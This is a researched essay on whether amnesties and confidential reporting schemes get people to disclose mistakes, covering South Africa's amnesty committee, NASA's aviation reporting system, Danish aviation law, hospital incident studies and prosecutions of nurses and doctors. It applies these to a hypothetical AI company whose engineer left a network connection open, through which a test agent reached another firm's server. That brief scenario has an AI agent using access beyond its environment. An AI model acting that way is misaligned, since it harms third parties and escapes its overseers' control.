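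Jimmy Carter removed the conditions on his first full day in office in January 1977. He pardoned everyone who had broken the draft law between August 1964 and March 1973, except people whose offences involved force or violence and draft system employees who had committed offences in their work. Men the government had never charged did not need to apply. Carter did not include deserters, many of whom were poorer and less educated than the draft evaders.

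The two programmes can't be compared by take-up alone, because a pardon that applies automatically has no applicants to count. Neither president was seeking information, but Ford's programme is still relevant to disclosure because it shows that many people will ignore an offer that is better than their current position. An employee who thinks the rule was unreasonable, or who doesn't realise she broke it, may not see an amnesty as meant for her.

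### Amnesty in exchange for the truth

South Africa required disclosure in exchange for amnesty. Its parliament created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1995, after the end of apartheid, and gave a separate amnesty committee the power to free individuals from criminal and civil liability. People on all sides of the conflict could apply. They had to apply individually before a deadline, show that their act had a political objective and disclose all the relevant facts. They did not have to apologize. Crimes committed for personal gain or out of personal malice did not qualify.

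South Africa's amnesty committee held public hearings on gross violations of human rights, where victims and their families could question applicants and oppose their applications. The committee published the names of those it granted amnesty, while the law treated any conviction for the same act as expunged. South Africa thus kept a detailed public account of what a person had done but removed the official finding that could be held against him, whereas a fault record usually combines the two.

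The committee received about 7,000 applications and granted fewer than one in five. Many of the refusals went to prisoners whose crimes had no political purpose, so the low rate does not mean that the committee rejected most political offenders who told the truth. It enforced the disclosure condition in some prominent cases. In 1999 it refused former policemen amnesty for the death in custody of the activist Steve Biko, because it found that they had not told the truth about how he died.

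Biko's family had objected to the scheme from the beginning. With other families, they argued in the Constitutional Court that parliament could not take away their right to see the killers tried or to sue them. The court ruled against them in 1996, accepting that without the incentive of amnesty much of the truth would probably never come out. Their objection has grown stronger since, because the state prosecuted very few of the people who were refused amnesty or never applied. Most of those who stayed silent therefore ended up with nearly the same protection as those who confessed in public and received amnesty.

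The threat of prosecution seems to have encouraged disclosure while it lasted. Many police officers applied for amnesty around the time when a court convicted Eugene de Kock, the commander of a police death squad, in 1996. Few senior soldiers did, and the same year another court acquitted the former defence minister Magnus Malan. Other differences between the police and the army may account for some of this contrast, but the condition r < pS would also predict that people came forward where they had seen that silence was dangerous.

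### Tax amnesties and the next offer

Tax authorities have repeated their amnesties often enough for economists to study what happens afterwards. Someone who uses one typically declares the missing income and pays the tax, and the government waives some or all of the penalties. *Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990) tested in a laboratory how amnesties affect tax compliance. Participants earned income, decided how much of it to report and faced random audits with fines. On average they reported less after an amnesty, and the prospect of another one also reduced compliance. When the experimenters combined the amnesty with tougher enforcement, compliance rose.

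Evidence from a real amnesty is less worrying. Alm and Beck (1993) studied Colorado's tax collections before and after the state's 1985 amnesty and found no lasting effect on their level or trend. The amnesty did not bring in a new group of permanently honest taxpayers or make existing taxpayers noticeably less honest. This is compatible with the laboratory finding, because the Colorado data cover one amnesty and provide little evidence about how people behave once they expect another. The laboratory experiment was able to test the effect of that expectation, though only with small sums of money and over a short time. Together, the findings suggest that a company can probably offer one amnesty without lasting harm to compliance, and should tighten its checks when the amnesty ends.

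### What an employer can copy

An AI company is in some ways closer to a tax authority than to South Africa or Athens. In those two states, the regimes under which people had committed the crimes were gone. The engineer's team, however, will prepare another test environment next week, so a single amnesty would not be enough.

Within the company, an employer can do most of what these governments did, including disciplining a manager who breaks the promise. To avoid the distillers' problem, the employer should have someone with the final say over discipline make the promise. An assurance from the engineer's team leader gives little protection if the head of personnel can overrule it.

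South Africa's parliament could also extinguish victims' legal claims, which victims resented. A company can't stop a prosecutor from investigating how its agent got into another firm's server, and it can't waive that firm's right to sue. It therefore has to tell the engineer before she speaks that its promise protects her job but doesn't protect her from prosecution or lawsuits. Otherwise she may disclose more than she would have chosen to, and the first colleague who hears about it will conclude that reporting is unsafe.

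A company also has more at stake than a court or an amnesty committee would in deciding whether the engineer has told the whole truth. If managers knowingly tolerated the shortcut, her full disclosure would implicate them, so they should not make that decision.

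## How does aviation waive the penalty without erasing the fault?

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States have reported mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has promised to waive certain penalties for people who report. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, and it keeps that finding on file. The system was set up in response to a crash that knowledge of an earlier near miss could have prevented.

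### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to fly that low. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier. According to *Early Warning*, a study of the reporting systems that followed, that crew had better weather and could see the mountain. The crew reported the near miss. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that United quickly warned its own pilots, but other airlines heard nothing. If an AI company sealed its own test environments after hearing from the engineer but told nobody else, its competitors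 would be as unaware of the danger as TWA was.

The accident investigators recommended a national system for reporting incidents, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The FAA set one up in spring 1975 and ran it itself. On the original form, the FAA promised to take no disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days. The promise also covered others involved in the incident and excluded only crimes, accidents, recklessness, wilful misconduct and gross negligence.

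These terms were generous, but people in aviation were uneasy about sending confessions to the body that could suspend their licences. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while directing the ASRS in the 1990s, says the FAA turned to NASA because of this distrust, since NASA did aviation research and had no enforcement powers. NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Reynard gives no count for the year the FAA ran the scheme, so it is hard to say how much the move to NASA increased reporting.

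### What happens to a report

The form has an identification strip at the top with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident, because it doesn't protect reports of either. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators, with the names attached. A pilot who wrongly thinks that damage to an aircraft doesn't count as an accident can lose confidentiality by reporting it.

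Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each of the other reports within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They combine reports of the same event and may call a reporter to clear up a detail. They can call only until NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter, because NASA keeps no copy. The reporter then has proof of filing, and nobody at NASA can look up who wrote the report.

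The analysts also remove the names of other people, airlines and aircraft. They choose less than 20% of reports, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, for detailed analysis and entry in a public database. NASA destroys the original reports.

When a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert without identifying details to whoever could fix it, but can't order a repair. In 2023, after an alert about confusing pavement, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots would not mistake the area for an active one. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern.

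Alerts are rare compared with reports. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Reynard thought the reports that didn't lead to alerts still had value, because reports that looked trivial alone could point to a serious problem when analysts read them together. He also worried that people would stop reporting if they never saw a result. In his day, NASA returned each strip with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest issue of its safety newsletter.

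### What the FAA forgives

The FAA makes two promises, the first of which concerns the report itself. Under 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use a report filed under the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except where it concerns an accident or a crime. This use immunity resembles the protection that the Supreme Court required for witnesses in *Kastigar*, but it binds only the FAA, not the courts.

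The second promise concerns the penalty. The FAA set out the current terms in an advisory circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). It will not fine a person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found, in any enforcement action, that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event.
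- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

The FAA added the last few words of the fourth condition to its circular in 2011. Pilots sometimes first heard of a violation when an FAA inspector telephoned several weeks after the flight, when the ten days had already passed. Many officials already waived the penalty in these cases, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, and the new wording made that practice official. The change matters for slips, because people can't report an error they don't know they made.

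The FAA imposes no penalty on a pilot who meets all four conditions, but it states in the circular that "a finding of violation may be made." DOM Magazine's *Changes To The Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities For Mechanics* warns aircraft mechanics that the waiver can let them keep working, but the finding will still go in their FAA file. Under the third condition, a person with such a finding also can't have another penalty waived during the next five years.

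The waiver's terms were more lenient until 1979, when the FAA tightened them after a dispute over whether it should waive penalties at all. Reynard thought the broader waiver would eventually have ended the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He believed a reporting system could work without waiving penalties, but not without use immunity. He knew the system better than almost anyone, but he was judging from experience, and the FAA has not tested his view by withdrawing either promise while keeping the other.

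Under the FAA's conditions, if the engineer had remembered the connection at midnight and closed it, she could have had the penalty waived for forgetting it. The waiver would not have covered opening the connection, because she did that on purpose. Once the agent had got into another firm's server, the event would look more like an accident, and she would lose both the waiver and the confidentiality.

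### Why the record need not stop people filing

In the earlier example, a fault record equivalent to a penalty of 15 was enough to keep the engineer silent, because her expected penalty for silence was only 10. Pilots can also get a fault record, but not from filing a report. The FAA can't use the report, so it can make a finding only if it learns of the violation in some other way, such as from radar data or a controller's complaint.

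Suppose a pilot has a 10% chance of being detected and would then face a penalty of 100, of which 15 comes from having the violation on his record. If he stays silent, his expected penalty is 10. If he files a report and qualifies for the waiver, he risks only the record, so his expected penalty is 1.5. With a 1% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1 if he stays silent and 0.15 if he files. He does better to file in both cases. If a company instead records a fault every time someone reports, the person reporting always receives the penalty of 15 and would do better to stay silent in both cases.

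The comparison leaves out the half-hour that NASA estimates a report takes, and it assumes that the pilot trusts NASA to protect his name. He has good reason to, since the FAA stated in 2021 that NASA had never breached confidentiality. A pilot with a finding in the past five years can't get the waiver, so filing brings him no personal advantage, although the FAA still can't use his report against him.

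An AI company could copy the principle by recording a fault only when it has evidence obtained independently of the report. Anonymity would be harder to copy. Removing a pilot's name hides who filed a report because a very large number of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but removing an engineer's name would not hide who filed it.

### When the airline helps to decide

NASA keeps reports anonymous, so an airline that reads about a confused crew in the public database can't tell whether the crew was its own and can't retrain them. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began at American Airlines in 1994, gives the airline a way to follow up. By March 2025, 262 operators were running 767 such programmes, usually with separate ones for pilots, mechanics and other groups.

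Each programme has a committee made up of one representative from the FAA, one from the company and one from the union or other employee body. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the FAA generally takes no action on a report that the committee accepts by consensus, and the committee typically works out how to correct the problem. If the committee rejects the report, the reporter could face enforcement. Reporters therefore speak before they know whether they are protected, although written criteria for acceptance make the outcome easier to predict.

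The ASAP committee gives staff a say in how their employer treats them, which NASA cannot do. The FAA's circular restrains only the FAA and does not prevent an airline from dismissing a pilot whose error it discovers itself. Under ASAP, the company signs an agreement, and the union can hold up a decision it considers unfair.

That agreement can also collapse. By the end of 2008, the pilots' programmes at American Airlines, Delta and its subsidiary Comair had all lapsed after disputes largely about discipline. Unions wanted firmer guarantees that the airlines would not punish pilots who reported, and managers wanted to keep the power to act in serious cases. Federal safety officials publicly urged both sides to settle, and the airlines later brought the programmes back.

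Pilots at these airlines could still file with NASA and have FAA penalties waived. They had lost only the promise about their jobs, but their unions thought it important enough to let the programme end over it. This is the closest aviation precedent for an AI company, because the company is the body most likely to punish the engineer. The episode is weaker evidence of how many reports an airline loses in such a dispute, since some pilots probably sent NASA reports they would otherwise have sent to the committee.

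### Denmark makes reporting compulsory

In 2000, Danish controllers and pilots had good reason to hide their mistakes. The authorities could use their own reports to prosecute them, and had to release the reports to the press on request. The air traffic control provider, the regulator and professional organisations were worried that people were not reporting when aircraft had come too close together, and a parliamentary committee asked them to explain the problem. Parliament changed the law in 2001.

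Denmark's new law made reporting compulsory, and people who fail to report can be fined. In return, those who report within 72 hours receive immunity from prosecution and discipline, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offence.

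The law also covers events involving two people. If a pilot reports a dangerous situation that a controller caused, the controller is still protected if he reports it too. Each has to worry that the other will file, as in the races that Landeo and Spier studied, but the second to report gets the same terms as the first.

At Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, only the incident investigators see the reporter's name. They may give it to management in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the person's competence. The company can then retrain the controller, limit which positions he works or withdraw his certification. Naviair regards these as safety measures, not penalties, though a controller who loses his certification may still feel punished.

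Denmark described the early results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for a conference of ICAO, the UN aviation agency. The authorities received 3,617 reports in 2002, of which about 24%, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control. The paper gives no earlier figure for air traffic control and says that people had not previously reported these occurrences. In flight operations, where an older reporting form existed, reports rose by more than 75%.

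Danish flying is very unlikely to have become 75% more dangerous in two years, so most of the increase must have come from people reporting events they would once have kept to themselves. But parliament introduced secrecy, immunity and a duty to report at the same time, and the regulator issued new lists of what to report. Any of these changes could have raised the numbers, and a fine for not reporting might have done so without any immunity. The results support the whole package, so an employer that copied only the immunity could not count on the same increase.

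### Close calls on the railways

American railways combined NASA's independent handling of reports with review by a joint committee. The Federal Railroad Administration began testing the Confidential Close Call Reporting System in 2007 at a Union Pacific site, and later added Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. An outside body, now NASA, receives each report and removes the names. A team of managers, union members and regulators then studies the report and recommends changes. NASA expects about 4,000 railway reports a year.

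The railway reporting system offers more protection than the ASRS. Railway companies sign the agreements, and people who report are protected from fines, loss of their certificates and action by their employers, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew both systems.

The railway regulator paid for an evaluation that followed the pilot sites over several years. The evaluators interviewed and surveyed staff and examined the railways' accident and discipline records. They reported better relations between managers and workers, fewer disciplinary cases and, at the first site, more railcars moved between incidents.

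The last of these results is the most useful, because it measures safety rather than willingness to report. The fall in disciplinary cases is weaker evidence, since the agreements barred discipline for many events. The railways had also volunteered, and a company whose managers and unions can agree on such a scheme may already be improving in other ways. With so few sites, the evaluators could not fully separate the scheme's effect from that of the people who chose to adopt it.

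### What report counts cannot prove

*50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA, 2026) puts the system's total at over 2.3 million reports and its usual monthly intake at more than 10,000. The system received about 400 a month in its early years.

Much of this growth reflects how reports reach NASA. In its 2025 filing, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 from their own reporting systems and only about 15% coming directly from the people who wrote them. The total also follows the amount of flying, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that pilots have become less honest. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

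A fall in reports is hard to interpret when it has no obvious cause like the pandemic. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs ASAP for small operators, saw monthly reports drop from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested seasonal effects, better safety or lower participation as possible causes. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the reduction an encouraging sign of effective safety measures, but said the foundation would watch for "Reporting Fatigue". Military reports were also heading for a fall, from 688 to 543 in a year. *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026), in the US Air Force safety magazine *The Mobility Forum*, considers less flying, too much paperwork and crews who don't see the point of reporting, but does not establish which explains the decline.

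Self-selection makes comparisons between groups just as doubtful. NASA warns that near collisions may seem more common in one area than another only because pilots there know about the system and are more willing to use it. In February 2026, pilots sent in about 69% of the reports and mechanics about 3%, but those shares are weak evidence of who makes more mistakes. NASA does think that at least as many events of a given kind probably happened as were reported.

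Even this assumes that the reports are true, and NASA does not check them, as it states in its *ASRS Database Online*. Reynard explained that analysts may not contact other people to confirm or refute a story. Once NASA has destroyed the original report, nobody else can check it either. Danish investigators do compare a controller's account with radar and voice recordings, but only because they know who the controller is. An unverified report is reason enough to inspect a taxiway, but it is a poor basis for deciding what caused an event, particularly when the reporter would prefer one explanation to another.

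Critics also complain that people file to protect themselves. Shackelford, an aviation law firm, notes that some see the scheme as a "get out of jail free" card, and AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* also says that pilots often file to obtain the waiver. The FAA offered the waiver to attract reports, so this motive isn't a defect in itself. A pilot seeking protection can describe a confusing chart as well as a public-spirited pilot can. He also has little to gain by slanting his account, because the FAA will not read it when deciding whether his violation was deliberate. The drawback, as Innes identified, is that self-interest prompts the fewest additional reports about events that nobody else saw.

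People seem willing to describe their own mistakes under these terms. Reynard wrote that reporters admitted human error in more than 70% of the roughly 297,000 voluntary reports NASA had received by the mid-1990s. But everyone who relied on the waiver knew the FAA might still record a violation. Because there is no comparable group of pilots who could report without that possibility, we can't tell from these figures whether they would have been franker.

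## Does recording fault make staff report less candidly?

Hospitals offer a better test of candour than aviation does, because patients' notes often contain evidence of mistakes that nobody reported. Researchers need this evidence because the number of reports depends on both how many mistakes staff make and how many they admit. If nurses on one ward make 20 drug errors in a month and report 10, while nurses on another make 50 and report 5, the ward with fewer errors will appear to have twice as many.

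To tell whether the number of errors or staff candour has changed, researchers look for errors without relying on staff reports, then check how many of them staff had reported. If reviewers find 50 errors in a sample of patient notes and staff had reported 10 of them, the reporting rate is 20%. Suppose staff report 20 errors from a similar sample the next year. If reviewers still find 50 errors, staff have become more candid, but if reviewers find 100, the reporting rate is still 20% and patients are in more danger.

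### Harm that nobody reported

Reviewers usually search patients' notes for triggers, clues such as an abnormal laboratory result or a blood transfusion, because reading every page takes too long. When they find one, they read further to decide whether medical care harmed the patient. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) used this method on 20 randomly selected records a month for four years at a Swedish hospital, and compared the results with staff's voluntary reports.

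Such comparisons usually find that staff report very little of the harm. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review in which voluntary reports covered about 4% of the harmful events that reviewers found with triggers. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, another review, puts the share at 2% to 8%. In 2011, David Classen and colleagues applied three detection methods to 795 records from three American hospitals and found 393 harmful events, of which staff had reported four, or about 1%.

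Most of this silence may have little to do with fear. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked into the reasons in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Investigators had already identified harm to a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. They asked the hospitals for any incident reports on those events. All 189 hospitals surveyed had a reporting system, but these had captured only an estimated 14% of the events.

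Hospital administrators told the investigators that staff had not seen 62% of the events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. If the administrators were right, fear of blame can explain only part of that 25%. However, they were explaining why other people had not reported, and a nurse who is afraid of her managers is unlikely to tell them. Some of the harm involved no mistake, so the 86% of events that went unreported does not measure hidden errors.

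A follow-up published in 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, examined patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harmful events. The hospitals had failed to capture 49% of the events, and the investigators couldn't tell whether another 16% had been captured. This time the investigators also counted an event as captured if the hospital had picked it up through another surveillance system, so staff may not have become any more forthcoming since 2008.

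The explanations were similar to those in the earlier study. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that hospital staff regarded 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects, not as harm. They found another 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. Staff said their hospital should have captured only 8% of the missed events.

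In 2012 the inspector general recommended that federal agencies draw up a list of events for hospitals to report, and the follow-up again recommended that they agree on what counts as harm. Staff at an AI company could also be unsure what to report. Most of the engineer's team opens the connection to install software, so a teammate who finds one open may see nothing worth reporting. A list that included "network connection found open" might change that, but a promise about his personnel file would not.

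### Better-led units, more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found higher rates of drug errors in hospital units with good leadership, though she had expected lower ones. Her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, covered eight units chosen at random from two city teaching hospitals, according to Psych Safety's summary of the same name. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had caused harm or could have, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per 1,000 patient days.

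Edmondson also sent a questionnaire to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 of them replied. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Another researcher, who had not seen the questionnaires or the error counts, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking was also very close to the ranking for errors, with one unit noticeably out of place.

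Edmondson concluded that staff in the open units were more willing to reveal their errors. Two findings support her. Harm from drugs that involved no human error was unrelated to how staff rated their unit, so patients in the open units did not simply react badly to drugs more often. When she looked only at errors known from voluntary reports, their correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, it was 0.31, which could easily be chance with eight units.

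Still, the study is small, and Edmondson acknowledged that "actual errors are confounded inextricably with detected errors". She could not show that the open units made fewer mistakes, or that their managers had caused the openness. The study also provides only limited evidence about fault records. The most relevant questionnaire item was "If you make a mistake in this unit it is held against you". Units that rejected this statement tended to have more detected errors, but the correlation was only 0.44 and not statistically significant.

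Edmondson's findings are more informative about managers. She told Harvard Magazine (*Secret Errors Kill*, 2001) that the differences arose between units of the same hospital, typically groups of four to 20 people, and had a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. Units in one hospital presumably share the same written rules on discipline and personnel files, so the rules alone are unlikely to explain why one unit was open and another was not. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". The investigators promised confidentiality in every unit, but staff in that kind of unit were apparently still less forthcoming than the rest.

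A later study, described in Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*, found that nursing teams reported more errors when their managers' actions matched their words about safety. This is also a correlation, but it fits the earlier point that staff judge a promise largely by what has happened to people they know.

### Mistakes in the personnel file

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, provides a safety culture questionnaire that hospitals can give their staff, and publishes the combined results. *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture* (Famolaro, Yount and colleagues, 2016) reported answers from 447,584 people at 680 hospitals. One of the 42 statements was "Staff worry that mistakes they make are kept in their personnel file." On average, only 37% of a hospital's respondents disagreed, the poorest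 result for any item.

That does not mean the other 63% were worried, since some of them chose a neutral answer. In the same survey, 51% on average disagreed that staff feel their mistakes are held against them, so at least 14% of respondents must have rejected that general statement without rejecting the one about the file. Some hospital staff seem to think their colleagues worry about a record even in places where people don't generally hold mistakes against each other.

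AHRQ has since dropped the statement about personnel files. The new version of its questionnaire uses the idea of just culture to assess the response to error, according to AHRQ's *New SOPS Hospital Survey 2.0*. In a presentation on the changes, AHRQ said that it had dropped 21 of the 51 original items, changed 25 and kept only five. The table compares the 2016 results with those in AHRQ's *2021 SOPS Hospital 2.0 Database Report* (2021). For the negative statements, the figures show how many people disagreed.

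| Statement or question | Favourable answers, 2016 | Favourable answers, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff feel that their mistakes are held against them | 51% | 62% |
| When someone reports an event, it feels as if the person is being written up, not the problem | 48% | 58% |
| Staff worry that their mistakes are kept in their personnel file | 37% | Not asked |
| When staff make errors, the unit focuses on learning and not on blame | Not asked | 71% |
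| Staff involved in errors lack support | Not asked | 65% |
| Share of staff who reported at least one event in the past year | 45% | 46% |

The change in the questionnaire could have produced much of the apparent drop in punitiveness between the first two rows. AHRQ reworded the statements and added a "don't know" option, so people with no opinion no longer had to choose a neutral answer. The hospitals also differed. They choose whether to submit their results, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* warns that they do not represent all American hospitals. Even if fear really did fall by ten percentage points, the share of staff who reported anything hardly rose. Candour could still have improved if staff made fewer mistakes and so had less to report.

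The newest published results are from 2024. *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, from the nurse leaders' association AONL, gives an average of 64% favourable answers on the response to error, from 284,036 people at 445 hospitals. The average was also 64% in 2021. Hospitals could submit data for the next round in June 2026, according to *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026), a notice from the Californian hospital association HASC.

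A survey of this kind can show what people expect to happen if they admit a mistake, but not how many stayed silent as a result. A nurse may worry about her file and report anyway because a patient could be hurt, while a colleague with no worries may not report because the form takes too long. The statement about personnel files was also about "staff", not the respondents themselves. To find out whether fear is linked to underreporting, researchers would have to compare each hospital's answers with the share of independently detected errors that its staff had reported.

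Staff can also believe that managers want reports without trusting them to be fair. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, found this pattern in the 2025 staff survey of England's National Health Service (NHS). About 86% of respondents said their organisation encouraged staff to report errors, near misses and incidents, but about 41% could not say with confidence that it would treat them fairly if they were involved in one.

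Staff may also stay silent because they expect reporting to achieve nothing. *Fear and Futility* (2023), by the National Guardian's Office, which oversees the staff who help NHS workers to speak up, reports that as many as half of respondents in some NHS organisations do not feel safe speaking up. Even in the best organisations, one in five do not. The office attributes their silence to a sense of futility as well as to fear. American hospital staff had some reason to feel that reporting was futile. Of the 40 reported events that HHS OIG traced in its 2012 study, 28 led to an investigation and only five to a change of policy. An AI company that removed fault records but left other connections open after the engineer's report would probably not receive many more reports.

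### Experiments on auditors

In *Reporting Self-Made Errors* (2013), Gronewold, Gold and Salterio asked financial auditors how willing they thought other auditors would be to report their own errors when superiors were very unlikely to find them. The researchers varied the type of error and how the firm dealt with people who made mistakes.

In *Error Management in Audit Firms* (2014), the same three researchers described to some auditors an office that blamed and punished people for errors, and to others an office that treated errors as something to learn from. Auditors were more willing to report errors in the second office. Because the researchers decided which description each auditor read, this result avoids the main weakness of Edmondson's study, in which something else might have caused both the managers' openness and the high error rates.

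The experiment has a different weakness, because the auditors were responding to an imaginary situation. They risked nothing by saying that they would report, whereas a real auditor might lose a promotion. The description of a blaming office also combined several things that a company can separate, including punishment, superiors' disapproval and the likelihood that someone would remember the error later. The audit experiments did not isolate the effect of a record, which would require telling every participant that nobody would face a penalty and telling only half of them that the error would go on file.

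### When the count affects pay

Workplace injuries are useful for studying candour because they often also appear in other records, such as a clinic's files or an insurance claim. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors at a large American construction site with injury records kept separately for the site. Contractors whose workers thought poorly of the company's approach to safety had left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in the log, compared with 47% for contractors whose workers thought better of it.

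The contractors' approach to safety might have affected both whether workers reported their injuries and whether managers recorded the ones they knew about. Managers have a clear motive to leave injuries out when their company's income depends on the injury count. The Shaw Group, a contractor at three nuclear power stations run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, collected about $2.5 million in bonuses for a low injury rate after its safety manager, Walter Cardin, falsified the injury records. A federal jury convicted him of fraud in 2012, and a judge later sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

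The workers in that case reported their injuries, but their reports were lost at a higher level, where promising the workers leniency would not have helped. An AI company could create the same problem by tying a research director's bonus to a low number of safety incidents. The engineer might then report the open connection to her team leader, and someone above him might classify it as routine maintenance. Such a bonus would also mean that each report hurt her whole team, so she would feel more pressure to stay quiet out of loyalty, even if nobody threatened her with discipline.

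Bonuses and discipline can also make injuries look less frequent than they are, so a company that judges the policy by the number reported will think it has succeeded. The usual remedy is to reward something that people can't improve by staying silent, such as the number of test environments inspected or the time taken to seal one after a report.

### Two prosecutions

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, meant to give a patient a sedative before a scan. She overrode a safeguard on a drug cabinet, took out a paralysing drug by mistake and missed several warnings. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died. Vaught admitted the error promptly, and the hospital dismissed her. Federal inspectors learned of the error only the following year, from an anonymous tip. In March 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross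 neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation, and the court could clear her criminal record if she completed it.

The American Nurses Association warned that Vaught's case could discourage reporting. The argument is strong because Vaught reported her error, as hospitals ask staff to do, and her own statements helped convict her. But her hospital could not have prevented the conviction by promising not to discipline her, because an employer's promise does not bind a prosecutor.

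The British case involved a junior doctor, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, who was treating six-year-old Jack Adcock at Leicester Royal Infirmary when he died of sepsis in 2011. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. A professional tribunal suspended her for a year, but the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, wanted her removed from the profession permanently. The High Court agreed in January 2018, but the Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

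Many British doctors believed the prosecution had used notes that Bawa-Garba wrote during her training to reflect on her mistakes. Some said they would stop writing such notes honestly. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said the notes were not part of the evidence before the jury. A false belief like this can silence people as well as a true one. An AI company would need to correct rumours about how it had treated someone, which is difficult if it has also promised to keep the case confidential.

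There are no good measurements of how reporting changed after either prosecution. The hospital survey helps somewhat with the Vaught case because its 2021 and 2024 rounds came before and after her conviction. The average for response to error was 64% in both rounds, so there is no sign of a large, lasting increase in fear across the hospitals that took part. But different hospitals took part each time, and an average can hide a sharp change among nurses in one state. In England, the National Guardian's Office reported in 2023 that NHS staff felt markedly less safe raising clinical concerns, but that was five years after the High Court's decision and followed a pandemic. Neither source counts errors that staff hid.

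The two cases also can't separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of a record of fault, since both women faced a criminal trial, a threat to their licence and national publicity. They are better evidence of how widely news of a case spreads, because doctors and nurses who had never met either woman discussed the cases as a reason to say less.

### What a company loses without names and records

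A company that doesn't record names loses information it may need to understand an event. Edmondson's paper begins with a patient recovering from heart surgery. An evening nurse noticed a bag of lidocaine, a drug for irregular heartbeats, hanging where there should have been heparin, which prevents clots. According to Psych Safety, the patient had arrived on the unit more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six professionals had been responsible for his care between the prescription and the discovery. An anonymous report would have been enough to get the bag changed, but the hospital would have had to identify those professionals and talk to them to learn why so many people had missed the error.

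NASA's analysts lose that chance once they return a pilot's identification strip. Hospitals can restrict information too much even when they know the names. In its 2012 study, HHS OIG found that the staff responsible for monitoring patient safety could not access information on a quarter of the events.

Records of individuals can also show that the same person keeps having trouble. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016), Studdert and colleagues examined ten years of malpractice payments using a national database that identifies each doctor, which allowed them to link claims against the same person. About 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of the paid claims. Doctors with three paid claims had roughly three times the risk of another as doctors with one.

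This is a good argument for keeping some records, but less clearly one for basing them on self-reports. The malpractice data came from payments to patients, which happen whether or not the doctor confesses. If a company tracked repeated failures only through self-reports, it would mostly identify the people who were honest about them. An engineer with four reports might be careless, or she might be the only member of her team who reports every open connection.

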